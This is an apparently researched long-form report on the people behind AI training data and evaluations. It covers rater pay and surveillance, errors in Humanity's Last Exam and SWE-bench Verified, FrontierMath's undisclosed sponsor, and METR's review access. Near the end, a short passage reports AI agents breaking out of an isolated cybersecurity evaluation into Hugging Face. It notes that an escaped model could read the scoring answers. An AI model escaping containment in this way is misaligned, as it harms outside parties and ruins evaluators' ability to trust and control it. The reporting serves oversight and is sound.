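Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Some wrote rubrics and others graded them. Some wrote ideal answers, or explained their reasoning step by step in the voice of a chatbot. In one kind of project, a team of consultants or bankers acts out a business, such as a mining company considering building data centers, and writes a hundred or more documents for it. A second team uses the documents to invent tasks that the model fails, then writes rubrics for those tasks.

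### From cents a task to $400 an hour

The consultancy Grand View Research valued the data-labeling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and expected it to pass $17 billion within five years, according to the AFP report *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025). Some companies that supply experts have grown much faster. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Its annualized revenue from AI training rose from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Its rival Mercor, founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week.

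The highest rates in the table below come from recruiters' advertisements that Bloomberg found and PYMNTS summarized in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The lower rates come from the AFP report, the Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), and *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity.

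| Workers | Pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler in Colombia who uses five platforms | 5 to 25 cents a task | Her own account |
| Part-time employees of American data companies | $14.60 an hour | Median in the survey |
| General raters of Google's AI at the contractor GlobalLogic | From $16 an hour | Workers' accounts |
| GlobalLogic's "super raters", some with doctorates | From $21 an hour | Workers' accounts |
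| Software engineers | Up to $120 an hour | Advertisements |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 an hour | Advertisements |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 an hour | Advertisements |

AFP reported that Remotasks, owned by Scale AI, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale replied that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

Pay for similar work can differ widely. The jobs site behind *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertisements from many platforms. On December 4, 2026, the median advertised pay for red-teaming jobs open to Americans was $150 an hour at AfterQuery and $50 at Mercor. For jobs in law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

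Advertised rates overstate what people earn per hour if they wait for tasks without pay. In the union survey, 26% of workers waited more than eight hours a week, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting time. A worker with the survey's median pay and hours, $15 an hour for 29 hours, earns $435 a week. If she also waits eight hours without pay, that $435 covers 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

### Google's raters

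Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for the Guardian. GlobalLogic hired 25 super raters in 2023 and later had almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. They compared answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, checked facts and flagged violent or sexual material.

One rater said her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, even though a task could involve reading and fact-checking 500 words or more. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". She once had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was no expert, and imagined a patient reading them in a car after being diagnosed.

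GlobalLogic had several raters judge the same answer, which should have caught some of these problems. If they disagreed, they met to settle on a rating. One worker told Bansal that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". If the company keeps only the agreed rating, it loses one of the two judgments it paid for, whereas Maskelyne's comparer saw both computers' figures before anyone changed them.

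Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google is right, hurried ratings don't directly make Gemini worse, but they can still mislead Google about how safe or accurate the model is, which may be just as serious for a safety claim.

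Raters had little protection if they complained. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had objected to differences in pay, according to an AFP report that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced. Layoffs had been going on all year, so the timing doesn't prove that the complaints were the reason, but other raters could easily have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

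### Two wider investigations

Between April and July 2025, TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer.

About 69% of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of these said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A worker at the data company Telus described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. According to the report, 87% of workers are "regularly" assigned tasks they haven't been trained for, but this seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". A more useful figure is the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more.

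Dzieza's interviewees were often better paid, but many described similar pressure. Nearly all those at Mercor said that as a project went on, they had to do more work in less time for less money. One project for Meta paid $21 an hour until Mercor ended it and invited the same people to do the same job for $16. Mercor replied that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

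*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by the Dutch research group SOMO, examines contracts and calls the work "largely precarious and invisible". Contract terms affect reliability most directly when they stop workers from discussing faults. Mercor, for example, lets its workers describe their work only in very general terms and forbids them to tell even their colleagues who the customer is if they find out.

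### Watched by the platform

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). It filed them with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of a worker on Scale's platform Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints allege that Scale let advertising and analytics companies track people while they worked, repeatedly made them verify their faces, and ignored their requests to see their own data, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026).

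Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers in Paris found that someone could use the records to replay a whole work session as a video.

Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. It said that it tells workers about its practices and they agree to them, and that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and ensures correct pay. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. However, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that in its notice about screen monitoring, Scale cites its "legitimate interests", not workers' consent, as its legal basis. The notice covers a separate tool from the disputed trackers. On some projects, this tool captures a worker's screen about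 once a minute, and an automated detection can lead Scale to withhold pay.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including Outlier accounts. A developer who pays for a chemist's judgment might instead get that of a stranger who bought the chemist's account. Identity checks could therefore make ratings more reliable, even if Scale's method turns out to be illegal.

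Platforms can thus know a great deal about workers whom readers, and often developers, cannot identify. Many workers know the developer only as "the client". A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that developers "keep us in the dark", so the company withholds information from its workers too.

Most of the data the platform collects is also of little use for judging a rating. Keystrokes may show that a doctor was at her desk, but not whether the question was in her field or which version of the instructions she was following. A developer could record those two facts with each rating, along with the time she took, without knowing her name. The printed tables at Greenwich did something similar by identifying the observer of each transit.

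Monitoring can make records of working time less accurate. Chris, a television writer at Mercor, worried that he would lose his job if he worked too slowly. He turned off the tracking software while he read instructions, and if he ran over the target time, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. Mercor's records would have understated how long his tasks took, and a manager who trusted them could have decided that the target was realistic, or even that it should be shorter.

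### Complaints and documented errors

Most of this evidence is about working conditions rather than mistakes. None of these investigations compared workers' ratings with correct ones, though it's reasonable to think that people make more mistakes when they have half the time.

| Possible cause of bad ratings | Evidence that it happens | Measured effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Short time limits | Many workers' accounts, and the survey | None published |
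| Changing instructions | Workers' accounts, and guidelines that the Guardian saw | None published |
| Raters without the right expertise | Workers' accounts, and a Google rule | None published |
| Raters who use chatbots | Experiments with crowd workers, and one expert's admission | Summaries became more alike |

Until December 2024, Google's contract raters could skip a question if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer. Google then told them to rate the parts they understood instead and add a note about the rest. It defended the change by saying that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, Android Authority reported. That is fair, but Google hasn't said whether it uses the notes to exclude those ratings or give them less weight. If it doesn't, a well-written answer with the wrong drug dose could get a good rating from someone who understood only the writing.

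Anyone comparing safety violation rates over time needs to know when the raters' instructions changed. In April 2025 GlobalLogic told raters that repeating hate speech or pornography was no longer a violation if the user had supplied it. Google said its policy on hate speech hadn't changed. Whether or not the policy changed, raters who followed the new guidelines would have recorded fewer violations even if Gemini had behaved exactly as before.

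The best-known error in Bansal's article dates from May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza. A super rater told her that he and his colleagues weren't very surprised, because they had seen a lot of "crazy stuff" from the models. But nobody has traced the suggestion to a bad rating. Raters may never have seen it, or they may have reported similar answers without effect.

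### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters' use of chatbots has been easier to measure. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text and used a classifier to detect AI writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

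Veselovsky and a larger group then tested ways to stop workers from using a model to write summaries. About 30% of workers used one when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Summaries written with a model were good but more alike. Workers asked not to use one left out more essential information.

Summarizing is an easy job to give a chatbot, so these percentages may not apply to experts who write rubrics. No public estimate seems to exist for them, although employees of data companies told Dzieza that they struggle constantly to keep AI writing out. A retail expert at Mercor, whose job was to invent requests that a model would fail, described turning to chatbots after her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to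 write a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot check that the result sounded human.

This also makes agreement between raters a weaker check. Suppose two raters each consult the same chatbot on a random 30% of their tasks. Both will consult it on about 9% of tasks (0.3²). If they copy its answers, they will agree on those tasks even when the chatbot is wrong. Maskelyne dismissed two computers for copying, but a manager who looks only at agreement would probably consider these two raters unusually good.

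### Well paid and still unnamed

Readers know as little about a lawyer who earns $400 an hour as about a labeler who earns a few cents a task, so the highest-paid experts can help separate the effects of pay on the quality of the work from those of anonymity. If the lawyer's rubrics are reliable, anonymity alone isn't enough to make work unreliable, but if they have the usual faults, low pay can't be the only cause.

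No data company or AI developer seems to have published the comparison this would require. Dzieza's interviews suggest that haste can cause trouble even when pay is reasonable. Katya, a former journalist, came to Mercor through an advertisement for jobs starting at $45 an hour. She enjoyed her first project, which paid well and had tasks that took several hours each. A later project was almost the same, but she also had to make the model fail, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less. She wasn't named in either project, so a change in visibility can't explain why the job got worse. But her pay fell as the pressure rose, so her account can't separate their effects, and she described her working conditions rather than the quality of what she wrote.

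Invisibility may also cause low pay. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that confidentiality keeps wages down because workers can't prove what they have done: "The silence is like their pricing power". A rater who has spent a year finding faults in medical answers can't show the results to her next employer, whereas a lawyer can ask for more because her license and reputation come from other work. If McMullen is right, raising the wages of unnamed raters would address one effect of their invisibility but not the invisibility itself.

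A developer could test these explanations by giving the same requests to randomly chosen groups of equally qualified doctors. One group would get higher pay, another more time, and a third public credit. Other doctors would then check the work for mistakes without knowing which group had written it. Comparing two existing platforms would cost less but be less informative, since a platform that pays $300 an hour probably attracts different people from one that pays $24.

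### Checking AI graders

Models have taken over some of this work. Anthropic stopped using human labels for harmlessness in 2022, and developers now often have models judge attacks, conversations and answers to test questions. One expert can write a rubric that a model applies to thousands of answers, so a developer needs fewer people to read them. The people who remain mostly write criteria, settle doubtful cases and check the model's grading.

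Checking is hardest when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a share *h* of answers is harmful. The grader catches a share *s* of these, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The share it flags is

flagged = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

If 0.5% of answers are harmful, and a grader flags 80% of those and 0.5% of the harmless ones, it flags about 0.9% of all answers, nearly twice the true rate. People who review the flagged answers can remove the false alarms, but they will then report 0.4%, which is too low because nobody has looked at the harmful answers that the grader passed. Pathologists had the same difficulty with Pap smears, since they usually saw only the slides that a screener had marked.

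Someone has to reread answers that the grader passed to find the harmful ones it missed. In this example, only about one in 1,000 of the passed answers is harmful, so a person who rereads 1,000 at random has a 36% chance of finding none. This work becomes more tedious as the model gets safer, and a developer under pressure to release the model may be tempted to do less of it. Readers would need to know how many passed answers people reread and how often they agreed with the grader.

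An AI grader trained on human ratings may also favor long, confident answers, as the raters did. Two copies of the same grader tend to make the same mistakes, so using one to check the other adds little.

Better models are also reducing the need for some experts. A linguist who had written three or four rubrics a week told Dzieza that by late 2025 he was lucky to finish one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when they spoke.

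## Evaluation builders since 2024

Developers still have to measure what models can do once the models outperform many of the people who grade them, and since 2024 they have relied increasingly on very hard tests. To make one, people write the tasks, check the answers, build the software that runs and scores the model, recruit participants for a human baseline, and correct the faults that users report after release. The work resembles that of the experts who write rubrics for training, but a mistake in an evaluation directly affects a published claim about a model.

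Popular tests often earn their lead authors many citations, so any gap in credit is probably among the people who check and maintain the tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a good place to look for this gap because its organizers rewarded question writers generously and several groups have since rechecked the answers.

### Prizes for questions that models failed

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It now has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, with short answers that software can grade. According to the paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors entered each question with its answer and an explanation, and several leading models then tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question went forward if no more than one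 model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening and went to human reviewers.

The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question also became a coauthor, and the paper lists contributors by their number of accepted questions. Nearly 1,000 people took part. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, names three groups in its byline, including the "HLE Contributors Consortium". Universities also publicized the work. Texas A&M (2026), for example, quoted its contributor Nguyen on why human expertise still matters.

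Question writers therefore stood to gain money, authorship and publicity, provided the models failed. A question with a wrong answer key easily meets that condition, because software marks correct answers wrong. The writer could have made the error without cheating or even noticing it.

### How the filter collects mistakes

Suppose contributors submit 2,000 questions and 5% of them, or 100, have a wrong answer key. Models are marked wrong on 95 of these, and on the other five they make the same mistake as the writer. They fail only 10% of the 1,900 sound questions, or 190. The filter then accepts 95 + 190 = 285 questions, and a third of them have a wrong answer key.

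In general, if a share *e* of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail a share *w* of those and a share *s* of the sound ones, then

share of accepted questions that are wrong = *e* × *w* / [*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *s*]

The result depends heavily on how good the models are. This table keeps *e* at 5% and *w* at 95%.

| Sound questions that models fail | Wrong keys among accepted questions | The same, if reviewers remove half the wrong ones |
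|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 33% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 83% | 71% |

Even if contributors were just as careful every year, the exam would get worse as models improved. The rates here are invented, and there seems to be no public figure for how many submitted questions had wrong answer keys. But the example shows why a low error rate among contributors doesn't guarantee an accurate exam, and why someone has to check the accepted questions much more thoroughly than the submitted ones.

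### Five minutes to check an answer

In the first round of review, one to three people with graduate degrees read each question and suggested improvements. The organizers and other reviewers then chose the final set. Phan and colleagues told reviewers they did not have to verify an answer's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. Many questions were so specialized that a proper check could have taken hours.

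In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, disputed about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used its software and human review to count the answers that published research contradicted. It also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted. FutureHouse had some interest in the outcome, since the audit advertised what its agents could do.

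The exam's organizers had already run a bug bounty to find mistakes, which ended on March 21, 2025, and settled on the final 2,500 questions on April 3, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. After FutureHouse's audit, they commissioned new reviews and added the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues argued that this was normal for such difficult material. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they would keep correcting.

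The 18% and the 29% come from different sets of questions and different rules, so neither refutes the other. Phan and colleagues also found that the disagreement rate was 25% with only one reviewer, presumably because a lone reviewer's own mistakes count as disagreements. Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong, and a reviewer spots 90% of those but also disputes 13% of the sound ones. She will then dispute

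0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.13 = 0.25

or about a quarter of all answers. An auditor who reports only the disputes would overstate the errors by two-thirds.

### Alibaba rechecks the whole exam

The Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, while several models tried the question up to eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided to keep 668 questions as they were. Two outside teams separately proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and Alibaba's experts settled on corrected versions of 1,143. They could not decide about the remaining 689.

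Many questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so it doesn't follow that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong. But some answer keys were clearly wrong. One gave the reticular formation, instead of the midbrain, as the site of damage in a patient with complete palsy of a nerve that moves the eye. Another, for a question about an algorithm, was based on tiny numerical differences between two software routines, which don't change the theoretical answer.

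The corrections raised models' scores by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. On questions whose wording or answer Alibaba had changed, accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. The seven models compared stayed in the same order, apart from two that had been tied. The faulty exam therefore still showed which model was best, but it understated how close the models were to expert knowledge.

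Alibaba may have overcorrected. Models helped flag suspicious questions and propose repairs, so an expert who deferred to them would have produced an answer key that models matched more often. Zhai and colleagues say that experts always made the final decision. Alibaba doesn't seem to have favored its own model, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, about as much as its rivals. But if a model and the original key agreed on a wrong answer, the models' attempts would not have prompted anyone to recheck it.

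### Tests that rejected correct code

SWE-bench Verified shows that more reviewers don't always solve the problem. It gives a model a description of a fault in a real software project, asks it to repair the code, and checks the repair with automated tests. The tests come from the projects themselves, so many of the people who wrote them were open-source programmers who had no idea that anyone would use their work to grade a model.

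In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on those 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

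| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention, so they reject correct code | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that nobody asked for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, for example, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but called the function something else would have failed. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three even though the description covered only one.

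The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the highest possible score would be 418, or 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress. An audit of failures also can't detect tests that accept bad code, because bad code that passes is counted as a success.

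OpenAI's other reason was that models had trained on the answers. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside information. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of certain problems. Faulty tests make memorization more useful, since only a model that has memorized the original code can produce the unmentioned function name.

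### Who gets named

| People who did the work | What readers can learn about them |
|---|---|
| Question writers for Humanity's Last Exam | Names, in order of accepted questions |
| First-round reviewers for the same exam | No heading of their own in the author list |
| Auditors who rechecked it for the organizers | Names, under their own heading |
| Outside experts who rechecked it for Alibaba | Typical degrees and fields |
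| Engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified | That they were experienced; the byline is "OpenAI" |

Checkers get less credit than question writers in these cases. The exam's named auditors are an exception, and some first-round reviewers may be listed as question writers. *HLE-Verified* lists 36 authors, all from Alibaba, but does not name the experts from its two suppliers.

It is harder to show that this lack of credit caused the mistakes. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam set the five-minute rule, which would have given a famous reviewer no more time than an unknown one. Their rewards favored writing questions over checking them, as in the two-task model, but their filter would have concentrated wrong answer keys even without rewards. SWE-bench Verified offers a better comparison. OpenAI did not name the engineers who audited it in 2026, yet they found faults that three earlier reviewers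 per problem had missed. More people worked on each problem in the audit, and they could see where a strong model kept failing. These two advantages explain the improvement without any change in credit.

Readers need to know how people did the checking more than who they were, but researchers often leave this out. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2023–2025 in which people had judged long pieces of text. Many left out how researchers recruited the judges, what instructions the judges received or how well they agreed with each other. The study counted even a vague mention of a detail as reporting it, so the real gaps are probably larger. It recommends reporting at least 20 such details, which it argues would take little space.

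Automation may move more people into the less visible jobs. *EternalMath* (2026) uses models to turn recent theorems into test questions and verifies the answers with code, which leaves people with what it calls "audit-level oversight". It contrasts this approach with Humanity's Last Exam, which spent $500,000 on prizes. Question writers got most of the credit for that exam, but a test made this way needs hardly any of them. It still needs someone to check that the questions make sense.

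### Mathematicians who did not know the sponsor

People who write test questions can also receive credit without being told who is funding their work. Epoch AI, a research group, recruited mathematicians to write difficult original problems for a test called FrontierMath. It announced the test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, which had paid for it. OpenAI did not allow Epoch to disclose the funding until shortly before announcing its o3 model that December. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that contributors had not been told.

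Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. For those, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Many contributors had not known about the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, first explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership. In a later statement, Epoch acknowledged that although the contract required permission to name OpenAI in public, it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

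Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but Fortune (2025) reported the agreement was only verbal. The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check. If the two sets of problems are equally difficult, a model that scores about 25% overall would have to do about 13 percentage points worse on those 50 problems than on the other 250 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller advantage from having seen the 250 solutions could easily go unnoticed.

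Nobody has shown that the secrecy made the math problems worse, and the mathematicians' skills didn't depend on who paid. But some of them might have declined to contribute, or asked for a written promise about training, if Epoch had told them who was paying. Readers who saw OpenAI's score in December also couldn't judge it properly without knowing that the company owned most of the answers. The main concern is the sponsor's interest, which people couldn't take into account because of the secrecy.

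### People to compare with the model

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about how models compare with people.

The small number of participants is a weakness because it makes the experts' average score less certain. If experts' scores typically differ from their average by about 10 percentage points, and five experts average 40%, the plausible range for the average of experts in general is roughly 28% to 52%. With 50 experts, it is about 37% to 43%. A model that scores 48% is clearly better than the average expert in the second case, but not in the first.

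Even a large group of human participants makes a poor baseline if they took a different test from the model, for example with less time, no internet access, or only a sample of the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models or expert opinion.

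Effort is harder to report. Participants who earn a flat fee may give up on a difficult question, which makes the model look better by comparison. They also have little to gain from a test that someone else will publish. Public credit might attract better participants, but a bonus for correct answers could increase effort even without public credit.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Maintaining evaluation software rarely attracts much attention. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and says it uses only the 484 of 500 problems it has validated on its own systems. In February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software models use to work on the problems, so its scores from before and after the upgrade may not be directly comparable.

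Mistakes in this software can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, models that can use a computer on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

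Evaluations of dangerous abilities need engineers who can keep the model inside the test environment and prevent it from accessing the scoring system. If they fail, the model may harm outsiders, and the developer can't trust the scores, because a model that escapes may be able to look up the answers.

METR's investigation was not about how OpenAI had staffed or rewarded the engineers who built the test, and there seems to be no public evidence that a lack of credit contributed to the break-in. A rushed schedule, an unexpected ability in the agents or an ordinary design mistake could each have led to it.

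### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Companies sometimes let an outside group examine evidence that they don't publish. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it free access to models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses an early Anthropic report on sabotage, meaning deliberate harmful action by a model. Anthropic let METR read the full draft and the version with confidential passages removed. METR (2026) also read an unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

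Access varies even between reports from the same company. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that AI would speed up its own development relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR saw only some of this, as part of other projects, and noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

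METR got much closer access to Anthropic that autumn. From August 12 to October 29, its staff worked at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but it needs a company's permission to get this kind of access again.

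METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate was 1.4 times.

Anthropic had the right to remove any private information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR was allowed to say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions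 were hard to describe without revealing their content.

Readers could thus easily identify the evaluators but couldn't see most of their best evidence, the reverse of what a reader of *HLE-Verified* gets. METR's reputation can help readers judge how far to trust the estimate, but they can't check how METR weighed the evidence. This matters more than usual because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A second outside group with the same access could interpret the material separately, as two human computers once calculated each table of the *Nautical Almanac*, and publish only whether it reached a similar figure.

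The terms did let METR disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded in its August report. To decide between the two views, a reader would probably need some of the evidence that Anthropic had removed.

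## Attempts to name, record and protect the workers

METR's evaluators are easy to identify, but most raters, red teamers and answer checkers are not. Scientists, companies, unions and governments have tried to name these workers, record how they work or give them legal protection. Six AI companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Few of these efforts were mainly meant to improve reliability, and hardly anyone has measured whether they do.

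### Credit by role

In 2012 Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, led a workshop on how to describe who did what in a study, according to *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023). The workshop resulted in the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, a list of 14 roles that its designers presented in *Nature* in 2014. Journals that use the list print a statement of each author's roles with the paper, such as writing the software or checking the results.

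Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* that nearly 850,000 papers from 2024 used CRediT roles to describe contributions, or 22.5% of that year's papers with available full text. Contribution statements are still uncommon in human-computer interaction research, according to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026), and many studies of data workers and red teamers belong to that field.

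The committee that maintains CRediT has published examples of tasks for each role. Much of the work behind a safety claim would fit one of them:

| Work | Nearest role | What the role covers |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling data | Data curation | Annotating and cleaning data |
| Attacking a model | Investigation | Performing experiments and collecting evidence |
| Checking an answer key | Validation | Reviewing, fact-checking and replicating |
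| Maintaining test software | Software | Testing, debugging and maintaining code |
| Finding people for a human baseline | Project administration | Recruiting participants |

CRediT describes contributions but doesn't set the criteria for authorship. Thousands of journals base their rules on guidelines that reserve authorship for people who helped write or revise the paper. *Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing* calls these guidelines an obstacle to including technicians, programmers and other specialists, who are often missing from author lists. A rater who works through a platform never sees the draft, so she can't qualify. If a journal collects roles only for authors, CRediT only adds detail about people the paper already names.

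The statements can also be wrong. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *Beyond Authorship*, examined 81,823 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* and found that in 9.14% of them, at least one author's stated contribution, such as only raising money, did not justify authorship. The study relied on authors' own statements, which editors struggle to verify, and *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) warns that people can manipulate CRediT statements just as they manipulate author lists. The method also could not find people who did the work and were left out, which seems to have happened to most of those on the university payrolls that Ross and colleagues studied.

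A record of roles could still make results more reliable. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* argues that such a record can help investigators who suspect an error or fraud, because it tells them whom to ask. If hiring committees counted validation as an achievement, people would also have more reason to do it. But there seems to be no study of whether papers with CRediT statements contain fewer mistakes than similar papers without them.

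The Science Council launched Britain's Technician Commitment in 2017 to deal more directly with careers. The more than 100 universities and research institutes that have signed it promise to improve technicians' visibility, recognition and career development, and to preserve their skills. This could help keep skilled people in the job, which an acknowledgment at the end of a paper probably won't do by itself. However, signatories assess their own progress, and nobody seems to have compared the reliability of experiments before and after an institution signed.

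### Names in AI laboratories' reports

Some AI companies have also published contributor lists. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 groups its contributors by the work they did, including evaluation. The 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists about 30 people under the heading "Data Annotation", some of them only by surname and initials.

System cards from 2026 name organizations more often than people. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 thanks a testing firm but none of its staff, and OpenAI described the human testers of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only in general terms. None of these passages names a rater, though Anthropic's card mentions its crowd workers. Four years earlier, OpenAI had thanked its raters by name in the InstructGPT paper.

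Naming every worker could do harm. Someone who labels extremist propaganda may become a target for the people who wrote it. A platform that wants to keep a customer secret may retaliate against a rater whose name appears beside the customer's, and people who want to buy the answers to a private test could approach a named answer checker. If naming were mandatory, some good workers would stay away. Employers can avoid these problems by letting each person choose a full name, initials or anonymity.

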